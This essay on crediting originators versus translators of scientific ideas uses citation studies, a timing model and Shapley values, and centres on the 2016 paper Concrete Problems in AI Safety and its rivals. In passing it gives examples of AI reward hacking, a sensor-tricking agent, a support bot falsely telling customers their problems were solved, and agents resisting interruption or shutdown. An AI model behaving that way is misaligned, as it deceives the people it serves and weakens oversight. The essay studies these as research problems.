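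The Cold War is harder to interpret. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians resumed, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems. But it is far from clear that American mathematics as a whole improved much once Soviet results became available. Americans may already have found the most important results themselves, or those results may have reached them despite the isolation.

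### Whether repetition makes a discovery inevitable

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether science had to turn out as it did. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* uses Ian Hacking's definition of contingentism, the view that a field could have developed into a science just as successful as the actual one but incompatible with it in some non-trivial way. Inevitabilists deny this. Multiples seem to support inevitabilism, because when people working separately keep reaching the same result, it can look as though there was nothing else to find.

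The objection to this inference is that the discoverers had much in common. Church and Turing both started from Gödel's work, were answering the same question from David Hilbert and accepted the same standards of proof. Their agreement is good evidence that this background tended to lead to their result in the 1930s. It doesn't show that mathematicians had to acquire that background, and a community with different questions might have produced equally successful work without either man's result. Agreement can also be mistaken, because people who share a false assumption can independently draw the same false conclusion from it.

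How much Church and Turing's shared background matters for the rediscovery test depends on whose contribution you imagine removing. If you remove only Turing, the shared background does no harm, because everything else stays the same and Church still has his result. If you remove Gödel, both lose their starting point, so the fact that two people succeeded is little evidence of how soon either would have done so without him.

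Ogburn and Thomas could accept all this, since they claimed only that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist. But then a person who supplies one of the preconditions may deserve a lot of credit for discoveries that look inevitable afterwards. Li and colleagues call breakthroughs inevitable but allow that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when they happen. The effect on timing is what matters if credit is measured by how many years sooner a discovery happens.

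### Papers that nobody used for decades

An idea can also go unused for a long time. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, defines a "sleeping beauty" as a publication that goes unnoticed for a long time and then, almost suddenly, attracts a lot of attention. The paper that brings it to attention is its "prince". When van Raan introduced the term in 2004, he estimated that about 0.01 per cent of papers qualified, but that figure depends on the cut-offs he chose for how long a paper must go unnoticed and how many citations must follow.

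Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided cut-offs by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient:

B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations a paper receives in year *t*, and ℓₜ is the height at year *t* of a straight line drawn, on a graph of citations by year, from the paper's first year to its peak year. The sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper that nobody cites until year 10, when it peaks at 10 citations, scores 45. If the same 10 citations come in year 20, it scores 95.

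Ke and colleagues scored about 22 million papers and found no clear boundary in the scores between sleeping beauties and normal papers. The highest score, 11,600, went to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, whose citations began rising sharply in 2002. The second highest went to a 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide, which became popular in 2007 because it was useful for producing graphene.

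Of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80 per cent received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. In 1977 Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a small club that had split in two. Hardly anyone noticed his paper for about 30 years, until Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used the club to test a method for finding communities in networks. Network scientists then adopted the club as a standard example, but they were mostly interested in Zachary's data, so the revival was narrower than the citation count suggests.

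A lack of citations doesn't always mean a lack of use, either. The sixth-highest score belongs to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal components analysis, which summarises large datasets in fewer variables. Its citations surged in 2002, but *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (Works in Progress, 2023) points out that every basic statistics course taught the method by then. The same is true of Ronald Fisher's exact test.

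Some of these papers could not be tested until better equipment existed. Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics ranks fourteenth, although it started a famous argument with Niels Bohr and made a headline in the *New York Times*. Conclusive experiments needed advances in laser physics that came in the early 1980s, so clearer writing in 1940 would not have made them possible.

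### Whether the later paper caused the revival

In 2021, researchers tried to identify princes on a large scale using Scopus, a database of 73 million papers. They took the most-cited 5 per cent of papers, adjusting for field and year, and kept the 1 per cent of these with the highest beauty coefficients, which left 36,847. Each paper's prince was the paper that later authors most often cited alongside it, provided it came out within five years of the start of the burst.

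When the prince appeared, 29.4 per cent of the pairs crossed a boundary between fields, compared with 38.2 per cent of randomly chosen citations from the same years. This seems to contradict Ke and colleagues, but they counted every citation to their top 1,000 papers and used the subject categories of journals. The Scopus researchers looked at one citation for each of a much larger set of papers and inferred fields from citation patterns. A closely related paper could easily revive an older one that then becomes popular in other fields. Some pairs may also have helped to join two fields, since 13.5 per cent began in separate fields and were in the same one by 2020, compared with 9.6 per cent of the random citations.

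The average gap between the two papers was 27.9 years. This figure is less informative than it seems, because it is about half the period the data cover, and the gap remained about half when the researchers shortened the period.

More seriously, none of this shows that the prince caused the revival. The researchers chose it because people cited the two papers together, which people might do for an unrelated reason. COVID-19 was the subject with the most pairs. A 2008 paper on how the SARS virus affects the brains of mice had 26 citations up to 2019 and 306 soon afterwards. Its supposed prince was a 2020 paper on breathing problems in COVID-19 patients. Researchers would surely have looked for work on SARS in 2020 even without that paper.

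The method also found only four of ten princes that earlier studies had identified. The researchers could not use how closely two fields were linked to predict which citations would lead to a revival. To show that a prince causes a revival, someone would need to compare similar neglected papers with and without princes, during a period when nothing else had made the subject more popular.

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, first used the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 paper that was itself neglected for decades. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that other researchers cited it only 10 times in 25 years. In 2004 Garfield co-wrote an article calling delayed recognition a myth. That same year van Raan named such neglected papers "Sleeping Beauties", and interest in the subject grew quickly. Garfield's 1980 paper then received 20 citations between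 2007 and 2010.

The new name may well have helped. But van Raan's 2004 paper didn't cite Garfield's 1980 paper, and large citation databases were making neglected papers easier to find at about the same time. The timing alone can't separate these explanations.

### Mendel's credit under the test

Gregor Mendel is the best-known neglected discoverer. He crossed pea plants, counted how often traits such as wrinkled seeds reappeared in later generations, and explained the ratios by supposing that parents pass on separate hereditary factors. He published in 1866, and in 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar findings. Biologists soon began to build genetics on them.

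Mendel does very well under the rediscovery test. Others reached the idea, probably independently, although historians have questioned how much de Vries had learned from Mendel before he published. Mendel's credit is the 34 years between his work and theirs.

Mendel was 34 years ahead, but biologists made little use of his lead. They started work on genetics after de Vries and Correns had published. If Mendel had never lived, they would probably have started at about the same time, from the same results. His credit is therefore close to zero if it is measured by when biologists began to use the idea. One reply to Wentworth similarly observes that Mendel got priority but doesn't seem to have had much counterfactual impact.

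Some people dispute that Mendel was neglected. Mir and Ausloos note that Garfield rejected that account in 1970, and a few botanists did cite Mendel before 1900. He would deserve more credit if any of them had built on his ratios, but a handful of citations can't show that anyone did.

Mendel's case also shows that a burst of citations can mislead. Biologists began citing him in large numbers because de Vries and Correns had arrived at similar results, so a search for princes might well turn up one of their papers. But the burst doesn't show that biology owed the idea to the revival of Mendel's paper, because the people who revived it already had their own results.

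If someone in the 1870s had persuaded botanists to repeat Mendel's crosses, genetics might have developed decades earlier. Under the rediscovery test, that person would have received no credit, because Mendel had already had the idea.

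## Where that test misses the work of translation

The rediscovery test uses only the year when somebody has the idea. Work on the idea may also have to wait until someone can put it into a form other researchers can use. Including the date when that happens changes who gets the credit.

### A model with two dates

Suppose work on an idea begins in year

A = max(I + w, T)

Here I is the year the idea first exists, w is the minimum number of years anyone needs to recast it for another field, and T is the year a capable translator is ready. Work begins in I or T, whichever is later. A contributor's credit is how many years later A would be without that person, if everyone else stayed in place, including whoever would have come next. The dates below are illustrative, not estimates for *Concrete Problems*.

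In the first case, somebody has the idea in 2008, recasting it takes a year, and a translator is ready in 2016. Researchers could have started in 2009, but they start in 2016 because no translator is ready sooner. Without the originator, someone else would have had the idea in 2012, early enough for work to still begin in 2016. Without the translator, the next capable person would have been ready in 2018, and work would begin two years later.

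Removing the originator therefore does not delay work, while removing the translator delays it by 2 years. The rediscovery test instead credits the originator with 4 years, because the idea would have reappeared in 2012, and the translator with none, because the translator had no new idea.

Planners of large construction projects use the same arithmetic. Estévez-Fernández (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Approach to Sharing Penalties and Rewards in Projects*, defines a project's duration as the length of its longest chain of tasks. A chain's slack is how long it can be delayed without delaying the project. In one example, task C can't start until tasks A and B are finished. If A takes 15 days, B takes 10 and C takes 8, the project takes 23 days, and B can run 5 days late without delaying it. The idea in the first case has seven years of slack, from 2009 to 2016, and losing its originator uses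 up only four of them.

Estévez-Fernández also observes that one firm can delay a project by itself, but finishing early takes several firms. Similarly, having the idea in 2000 would not have started the work any sooner. A translator who was ready in 2005 would have brought the start forward, but only to 2009.

The originator gets zero credit because someone else would have had the idea in time, even though the translator needed somebody to have it. Rewarding people on this basis would give the originator nothing, which is a poor way to encourage people to have ideas early. Economists know a version of this problem from patents. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, noted that most of the economic literature on patents had studied innovations in isolation and neglected what early innovators do for later ones.

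### When both people matter

The second case differs only in that, without the originator, nobody else would have had the idea until 2019. Recasting it would have taken until 2020, so the originator's absence now delays the recast version by four years, while the translator's absence still delays it by two.

| Who is missing | Work begins, first case | Delay | Work begins, second case | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
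| Nobody | 2016 | 0 | 2016 | 0 |
| The originator | 2016 | 0 | 2020 | 4 |
| The translator | 2018 | 2 | 2018 | 2 |
| Both | 2018 | 2 | 2020 | 4 |

The rediscovery test credits the originator with 11 years in the second case, from 2008 to 2019. This is nearly three times the delay that the originator's absence would cause, because for seven of those years nobody had translated the idea.

The two credits in the second case add up to six years, but losing both people would cause a delay of only four. Both credits include the period from 2016 to 2018, because those two years would be lost if either person were missing. In this model, the delay from losing both people always equals the larger of the two separate delays, so adding the credits counts the smaller one twice.

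Overlaps like this are common when people depend on each other. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on measuring the impact of donors and charities, describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. The project would fail if either donor withdrew, so each can claim all 15 units, for a total of 30. The total can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz each get zero credit for calculus, because the other would have invented it.

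The subtraction is correct in both cases, because each credit describes what would happen if one person were missing and everyone else were present. The mistake is to add the credits together or treat them as shares of a whole.

### Dividing the four years

One way to get shares that add up is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games. The contributors are treated as arriving one at a time, and each contributor's share is the number of years they save on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

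In the second case, work begins in 2020 if neither person is present. If the originator arrives first, the start moves to 2018, and the translator then moves it to 2016. If the translator arrives first, the start stays at 2020 because the idea still won't exist until 2019. The originator then moves the start to 2016, saving all four years.

| Order of arrival | Years the originator saves | Years the translator saves |
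|---|---|---|
| Originator, then translator | 2 | 2 |
| Translator, then originator | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 |

The originator gets 3 years and the translator gets 1. In effect, they split evenly the two years that would be lost if either were missing, and the originator also gets the two years that depend on the originator alone. In the first case, the same procedure gives the originator 0 years and the translator 2.

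For any number of contributors, *n*, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out contributor *i*, and v(S) is the number of years saved when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

*Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa, 2024) uses this formula to divide the cost of a late project among its tasks, and one of its examples shows how averages can mislead. Two tasks run side by side, and the project incurs a cost of 1 for each day beyond six. Both tasks take seven days, so the cost is 1. Each was expected to take five days, so a rule that looked only at expected lengths would charge them half each. But the first task could have taken anything from 0 to 10 days and the second anything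 from 2 to 8. When these ranges are taken into account, the first task's share is about 0.32 and the second's about 0.68.

The date when somebody else would have had an idea is very uncertain, so it is better to work out the credit for each plausible date and average the credits than to put the average date into the model. Suppose the idea was equally likely to have reappeared in 2012 or in 2019. The average date is the middle of 2015, which gives the originator a credit of half a year. But the true delay would have been either nothing or four years, which averages two years. Averaging the credits instead gives Shapley shares of a year and a half each.

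The shares also depend on whether a group counts as one contributor or several. *Shapley values* gives the example of a charity that sends reminders about vaccinations a government provides. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that were all necessary. The same problem arises in the second case if the paper has six authors who count separately. If the translation needed all six, the originator's share falls from 3 years to about 2.3, and the authors together get about 1.7. If any one of them could have done it alone, the originator gets about 3.7 years and the six authors share the remaining 0.3. In each version, work begins in 2016 with the paper and in 2018 without it.

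That makes Shapley shares an unreliable basis for saying how much a particular person achieved. They can also mislead someone deciding what to do. *Shapley values* recommends them for decisions, and the example of the two donors shows why. Each donor could instead spend $1,000 on a separate project that produces 10 units. If both choose the joint project because each expects to claim all 15 units, they produce 15 units in total when they could have produced 20. But if one donor has already paid into the joint project and can't take the money back, the other can add 15 units by joining or 10 by going elsewhere. The second donor should join, although the Shapley share from joining is only 7.5.

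A translator is usually in that second donor's position, because the idea is already in print. In the second case, a translator deciding in 2016 whether to write the paper should count the full two years, whatever share of the credit a historian might later assign.

### Why restatements get too little credit

To apply the rediscovery test, a historian has to list everyone who had the idea and when. If a restatement's author knew the original, the historian leaves the restatement out as a duplicate. If its author seems not to have known the original, the historian counts it as a rediscovery, which reduces the originator's credit. Either way, the list doesn't record that people started working on the problem because of the restatement.

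In a 1916 address on logic, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead said that coming near to a true theory is very different from grasping its precise application. His example was Aristotle and his successors, who had come very near to the idea of a logical variable. He added: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." Whitehead meant that the first person to state a result has seldom fully understood it. Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, has occasionally found people mistaking the line for a version of Stigler's law, the joke that no discovery carries the name of its real discoverer, which is nearly the opposite. On Whitehead's view, some entries on a list of repeated discoveries don't belong there.

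Economists have argued over a case of this kind. Several people, including the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and a group in Stockholm, had apparently reached parts of John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* before he published it in 1936. Patinkin rejected their claims in *Anticipations of the General Theory?*, arguing that they had mostly worked on different problems and that, where the problem was similar, their treatment of it was not part of their "central messages". *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that this emphasis on central messages neglects the established sociology of knowledge.

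Kalecki's own reaction suggests another view. According to a recollection in The New York Review of Books, he had worked out the main points by 1933, in essays written in Polish, and had taken a year's leave to write the book when someone in Stockholm gave him Keynes's. He spent three days ill in bed, then decided that the ideas would "get across much quicker" with Keynes, who was better known. He never publicly claimed to have reached them independently.

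If Kalecki's essays contained the same idea, Keynes gets no credit for it under the rediscovery test. If Patinkin is right, Keynes was the originator and gets all the credit. Kalecki seems to have thought the idea was the same but Keynes would still make a large difference to when people used it. This was only one man's guess, and it was more about Keynes's fame than the form of the book. But it was a guess about A, and the test doesn't use it, whichever way we fill in the list.

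Armstrong's central message was about superintelligences with bad goals, while Amodei and colleagues mostly had ordinary robots in mind. A strict reader of Patinkin's rule could therefore conclude that Amodei and colleagues originated the problem of side effects and that Armstrong had not anticipated their work at all, even though they cite him for an earlier version of the problem.

The test also errs because it dates ideas, while researchers need problems they can work on. Under the test, Armstrong's post counts as a statement of the idea just as much as a paper with an experiment, even though the post did not define a quantity that a learning agent could compute. In the model's first case, the test uses only the dates 2008 and 2012, and neither affects when work begins.

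Dating when a problem became usable is harder, because it may be usable for some people and not others. When Leike and colleagues introduced their gridworlds in 2017, they listed four recent efforts to turn worries about AI into technical problems, including *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's 2014 agenda. The agenda offered real technical problems to anyone comfortable with mathematical logic but very little to somebody who trained neural networks. T therefore has to be the date the problem became usable for a particular audience. A historian who chose logicians could put it at 2014 and conclude that *Concrete Problems* added nothing.

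The third difficulty is that an apparent rediscovery may come from the translation itself. Suppose a 2018 paper describes the same problem in different words and cites nobody. If its author learned of the problem from a colleague who had read the 2016 version, the paper doesn't show that the next translator was only two years behind. Without the 2016 version, the next translator might not have been ready until 2023, and the first translator's credit would be seven years instead of two.

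A missing citation is weak evidence of independence. Mir and Ausloos found that Eugene Garfield wrote 24 more articles on delayed recognition after his 1980 paper on the subject, and that four of them don't cite it, though he obviously knew about it. The databases that historians use also have gaps. Mir and Ausloos assembled 234 works that cite the 1980 paper, but a search of Scopus found 45 and a search of Web of Science found 93. Garfield published mostly in a magazine he owned, which these databases cover unusually badly, but their coverage is also unusually bad for internet forums, where much of the early writing on AI safety appeared.

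Descent can also bias the result in the translator's favour. Once a good translation is out, people who were preparing their own may drop the project or write something else. Their attempts then go unrecorded, so the translator looks harder to replace than they were.

### Where the test works

The rediscovery test gives the right answer when the idea itself is the bottleneck. Suppose a translator has been ready since 2010, but nobody has the idea until 2015. Translating it takes a year, so work begins in 2016. Without the originator, the idea would have come in 2019 and work would have begun in 2020, a delay of four years, which is also the gap between the two discoveries. If another translator had been ready by 2012, the first translator's absence would not have delayed the work. Something like this probably happens whenever a mathematician proves a theorem that colleagues in the same specialty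 can use as soon as they read it.

When the idea has to wait for a translator, the test should be corrected so that the originator's credit is the gap between discoveries minus the slack, or zero if the slack is larger. In the first case, the gap is four years and the slack is seven, so the credit is zero. In the second, the gap is 11 years and the slack is still seven, so the credit is four years.

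The test also works on translations if one asks when the next translation would have come. In both of the main cases the answer is 2018, so the translator's credit is two years, which agrees with the model. So the usual advice to look for discoveries nobody else is close to making can stand, as long as people also look for neglected translations. Translators can also be as replaceable as anyone else. If five groups had been about to publish much the same paper in 2016, the first would deserve credit for a few months at most.

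That question is hard to answer in practice, because someone who could have translated an idea in 2018, but didn't need to, has usually left no record. Having an idea early is easier to check, since there may be a dated paper or forum post.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats I and T as unrelated, but the originator may be the reason a translator exists. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky about badly chosen goals more than two years before they published on the subject. If the translator in the first case became interested by reading the originator, removing the originator could also make T later. If T moved four years later, to 2020, the originator's credit would rise from zero to four. This is probably the best reason to doubt any calculation that gives an originator no credit.

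One person may also both originate an idea and translate it. In 1955 Garfield proposed an index of scientific citations in a paper that drew little attention for almost 50 years. Ke and colleagues traced its revival around 2000 to Garfield's own later articles on using citations to evaluate journals, which influential authors in two other areas had cited. When the originator is also the translator, the credit does not need to be divided, and in the second case that person would get all four years.

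Technology may matter more than either person. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and in 2008 few agents were capable enough to exploit a reward in an interesting way. One could add a third date, E, for the year when suitable systems exist:

A = max(I + w, T, E)

If E is 2017 in the first case, work begins in 2017 with the translator and in 2018 without one, so the translator's credit drops from two years to one. If E is 2018 or later, the credit drops to zero.

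A more basic limitation is that the model treats the idea as the same before and after translation. Between Armstrong's post and the first gridworlds, side effects became a problem researchers could program, but the hurricane objection was left out. For anyone mainly worried about the hurricane, work on the idea had not really begun when students started experimenting with boxes on a grid. The model can't show this because its single date A doesn't specify which version of the problem people are working on.

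The model also leaves out the possibility that a translation sends people in a poor direction. Raji and Dobbe argued that researchers should develop safety mechanisms by studying real failures and checking their methods against those failures, and that theoretical descriptions of a problem can misrepresent how engineers make decisions. Suppose a second translator, ready in 2018, would have started from crash reports instead of an imaginary cleaning robot. Removing the first translator would still delay the work by two years, but the work might have been better.

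Suppose the first version produces 10 units of useful research a year from 2016, and the second produces 12 a year from 2018. The first stays ahead until 2028, when both have produced 120 units, and then falls behind. On these numbers, the first translator did good for 12 years and harm after that, although their credit under the model stays at two years throughout. The harm would disappear if researchers moved to the better version as soon as it came out, but they might be slow to move if the first version had already shaped their test environments and reviewers' expectations of a safety paper.

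## Whether someone else would have made the same translation

The translator ready in 2018 in the model was hypothetical, but *Concrete Problems* had real competitors, some of them published before it. We can therefore ask how long the field would have waited for the next adequate version. An adequate version had to restate side effects, reward hacking and oversight in a text that machine learning researchers would take seriously, and offer something to try on existing systems. It did not have to cover safe exploration or distributional shift, because researchers were already working on both.

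### The call to arms of 1994

Weld and Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried something similar 22 years earlier. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they asked how a programmer could write down Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They deliberately chose mundane examples. In one, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a "softbot", or software robot, deletes irreplaceable documents to bring disk use below 90 per cent, as it was told to do.

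They wrote for researchers in classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. They added two kinds of constraint. The stronger one, "dont-disturb", protects a condition C throughout the plan. For every instance Cθ of the condition and every step *j*,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Here W₀ describes the world at the start, Wⱼ describes it after step *j*, and ⊨ means "implies". Whatever held at the start must still hold after each step. The weaker constraint, "restore", lets the agent change things along the way if it restores them by the end, and a direct order overrides this constraint when the two conflict.

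Suppose the softbot must never delete a file that isn't backed up on tape. Its planner considers deleting a paper to free space, checks that action against the constraint and finds a violation. It can copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free space. If it can do neither, it refuses the order. Weld and Etzioni showed that the check runs in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as plans grow.

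In some ways the 1994 paper was a more complete translation than *Concrete Problems*, which has no algorithm and defines none of its problems as exactly. When Olah announced *Concrete Problems* in 2016, he described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative", but the 1994 paper was neither. It owed nothing to the later safety community. The US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation helped to fund it, and it appeared at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences.

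Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, was subtitled "a call to arms" and ended with a list of open questions. The most explicit answer came seven years later in a workshop paper by Pynadath and Tambe (2001), *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues gave the 1994 paper one sentence under related efforts and did not use its constraints in their own discussion of side effects. Amodei believed that sceptics such as Etzioni had held back because nobody had told them what safety work would involve, which is hard to reconcile with Etzioni having helped to explain it himself in 1994.

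Timing explains more of this than poor wording, which can't explain much because the paper was in its readers' own technical language. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the starting state, that its actions had fully predictable effects, and that nothing else changed the world. Such an agent can safely compare everything with the starting state, but few useful agents work in those conditions. Weld and Etzioni also thought people were about to deploy agents that could do real damage, but the reports of coding agents that wiped their users' disks date from 2026.

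The audience also changed over the following two decades, as AI researchers increasingly turned to probability and statistical learning. Someone training a neural network in 2016 usually had no list of logical sentences to protect. When a field's technical language changes, an earlier translation can go out of date, and then someone has to do it again.

The two cases differed in support as well as timing. In 2016 there were grants for AI safety and laboratories that wanted to hire people to work on it, and Weld and Etzioni had neither. One failed case isn't enough to tell whether better agents or more support would have changed the outcome.

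### The versions of 2015 and 2016

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reproduces an article they published in *AI Magazine* in 2015. An earlier version with the same title dates from January 2015. The article covers failures of AI systems as well as labour markets, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars.

The discussion of validity in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to *Concrete Problems*. A proof that an agent is safe shows that if the environment satisfies some assumptions φ, the agent's behaviour will satisfy some requirements ψ. The assumptions may be false in the real world, which is roughly the problem of distributional shift. The requirements may also be wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible will empty its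 container onto the floor and clean it up again. Russell and colleagues took this example from the 2010 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig. Thousands of students must have read about reward hacking there, but it did not become a subject of machine learning experiments.

The article did not supply those experiments, so it would have been a poor substitute for *Concrete Problems*, but it did help that 2016 paper get funding. After a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute published the research priorities alongside its call for proposals. One of the resulting grants supported Paul Christiano, and *Concrete Problems* acknowledges it.

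Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six authors, had written down much of the approach a year earlier. His 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, was practically a first attempt at the same translation. He wrote it as a doctoral student in machine learning and hoped that other AI researchers would respond with their own views. The essay moves from ordinary engineering to "extraordinary engineering", and then to research that people could do now toward long-term goals.

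The closest rival came from MIRI, which had previously avoided topics that ordinary AI researchers were likely to cover. On 4 May 2016, seven weeks before *Concrete Problems*, MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team would spend at least a year on eight problems in machine learning. Several closely resemble problems on the later list:

- An AI that builds a house for a homeless family should not tear down nearby houses for materials, which is the problem of side effects.
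- An AI that should put a strawberry in a room may trick its sensors into reporting one, which is reward hacking.
- An AI that writes stories should also report whatever a human needs to know to judge them, such as whether it plagiarised. This is part of the oversight problem.
- A classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days should ask about a tank in sunshine, which is a case of distributional shift.

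MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on 27 July, five weeks after *Concrete Problems*. In that agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) acknowledged "a fair amount of overlap" with *Concrete Problems*.

Anyone who accepts MIRI's agenda as an adequate version must conclude that *Concrete Problems* saved five weeks at most. But the two call for different work from a researcher. Jessica Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees, for instance that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, Taylor explained one method that offers such a guarantee, called "knows what it knows" learning. The learner keeps several models that fit the data so far and queries a human whenever they disagree by more than a set amount. This works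 if the true model is among the candidates and the candidates are of a very simple kind. Taylor pointed out that the first condition won't hold in the real world, and a neural network that recognises photographs doesn't meet the second. A mathematician could work on this, but someone who trained large networks had no obvious experiment to run.

MIRI didn't get far with the agenda either. Its *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI found these problems "less obviously tractable" than its other work and reduced its focus on them. The researchers working on them left for other projects. Lack of money wasn't the reason, since MIRI raised $5.8 million that year, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. MIRI had also started keeping many of its results private, which would have made it hard for outsiders to build on any success.

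Two groups also wrote papers in 2016 about whether an agent will let people switch it off, the problem that the list in *Concrete Problems* mostly left out. Laurent Orseau worked with Stuart Armstrong, who had written the original post on reduced impact. They proved that some standard learning algorithms don't learn to resist interruption, and showed how to modify one that does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues modelled a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the owner's decision to press it is useful information. Each group made one idea from the safety literature precise enough for machine learning researchers to study, but neither attempted a general list.

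| Version | Date | Ties to *Concrete Problems* | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni | 1994 | None, apart from a citation | An explicit response in 2001 |
| Russell and colleagues | 2015 | Guided a grant programme that funded Christiano; Daniel Dewey commented on the 2016 paper | An open letter with over 8,000 signatures; research grants |
| Steinhardt's essay | 2015 | Steinhardt was an author of both | Parts of the 2016 paper |
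| MIRI's agenda | May and July 2016 | Christiano suggested ideas; Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt discussed it | MIRI cut back the work in 2017 |
| Papers on interruption and the off switch | 2016 | Orseau and Hadfield-Menell commented on the 2016 paper | A test in DeepMind's gridworlds |

Only the 1994 paper was clearly independent. Taylor said in the talk that researchers can be more confident when "relatively independent approaches" reach similar conclusions, but MIRI's agenda and *Concrete Problems* were not independent in this sense, because their authors had been exchanging ideas. Their agreement is weak evidence that people outside that exchange would have drawn up the same list.

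These ties suggest that the paper itself was easier to replace. If *Concrete Problems* alone had not appeared in June 2016, Christiano, Steinhardt and Russell would still have had the same interests, and the grants would still have been paid. So many people were already working along these lines that a replacement would probably have come quite soon. If Christiano had been missing too, MIRI's agenda would have lost one of its sources, and the replacement could have taken longer.

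### Other reasons for the growth after 2016

Research on AI safety grew after *Concrete Problems*, but several other things changed at about the same time. The most important was probably progress in deep reinforcement learning. Amodei told Seth Baum, in the interview that Conn published, that deep reinforcement learning had particularly interested him over the previous year, and mentioned that Google had begun using it to control power in its data centres. A system that runs machinery can do damage before anyone steps in, whereas somebody can usually correct a speech recogniser's mistakes in the transcript. Agents would have gained control of machinery even without the paper.

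Better agents also make reward hacking easier to see. Taylor and colleagues observed that a program trained to get a high score in a video game will exploit any glitch that raises the score, and that a smarter program finds more glitches. They cited a 2013 example in which even a fairly weak learner exploited glitches.

Public failures were another influence. Amodei was bothered that Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. He described the software as a classifier that lacked context and had poor training data. Many people would call the same failure discrimination, and *Concrete Problems* left fairness to other researchers. A scandal like this can persuade a company to study its mistakes, but that research could be treated as work on either safety or fairness.

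Donors had begun to fund AI safety research more than a year before the paper. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind had signed the 2015 open letter, and their support persuaded Musk to pay for research. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists first-round awards totaling $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Some of this went to other kinds of work, including AI Impacts' study of when AI might match human abilities. Still, the grants may help explain why safety publications were already rising in 2015.

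OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano did their follow-up work, opened in December 2015, so it also existed before the paper. The field was expanding too. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* described AI research as "more visibly exciting and well-funded", and a larger field will publish more safety papers even if its members are no more interested in safety than before.

Together, these changes determined how many graduate students were looking for an experiment to run, though none of the changes supplied one. If *Concrete Problems* had appeared in 2010, it might have done little better than the 1994 paper.

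### Research or ordinary bug fixes

Some people think that companies would have done this work anyway. Nobody can sell a cleaning robot that wrecks furniture, so a manufacturer has to solve at least its own version of the side-effects problem, and it keeps most of the benefit. But competitors can use a general theory of safe agents for free, and research on machines that nobody can build yet has no customers. Companies should therefore be quickest to pay for safety research that is closely tied to existing products.

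This argument weakens the case for crediting *Concrete Problems*, which connected safety problems to existing systems. The more clearly a translation connects a problem to existing systems, the more likely it is that somebody would soon have studied the problem without it. By the same reasoning, MIRI's work on mathematical logic was much harder to replace, whatever its value.

The opposing view is that without a safety community, engineers would have treated these failures as ordinary bugs. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service program for each complaint it closes, and the program learns to close complaints by telling customers that their problem has been solved. The company changes the reward and adds some monitoring. Another company fixes a similar failure in a different program the same way, and nobody asks whether the two failures have a common cause.

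The history before 2016 gives this view some support. A textbook used the cheating vacuum cleaner to teach readers to write better requirements. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about a classifier in his laboratory that told insects apart very accurately. It relied on the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which people had prepared on different days. For years, people told such stories mainly as warnings to check one's data.

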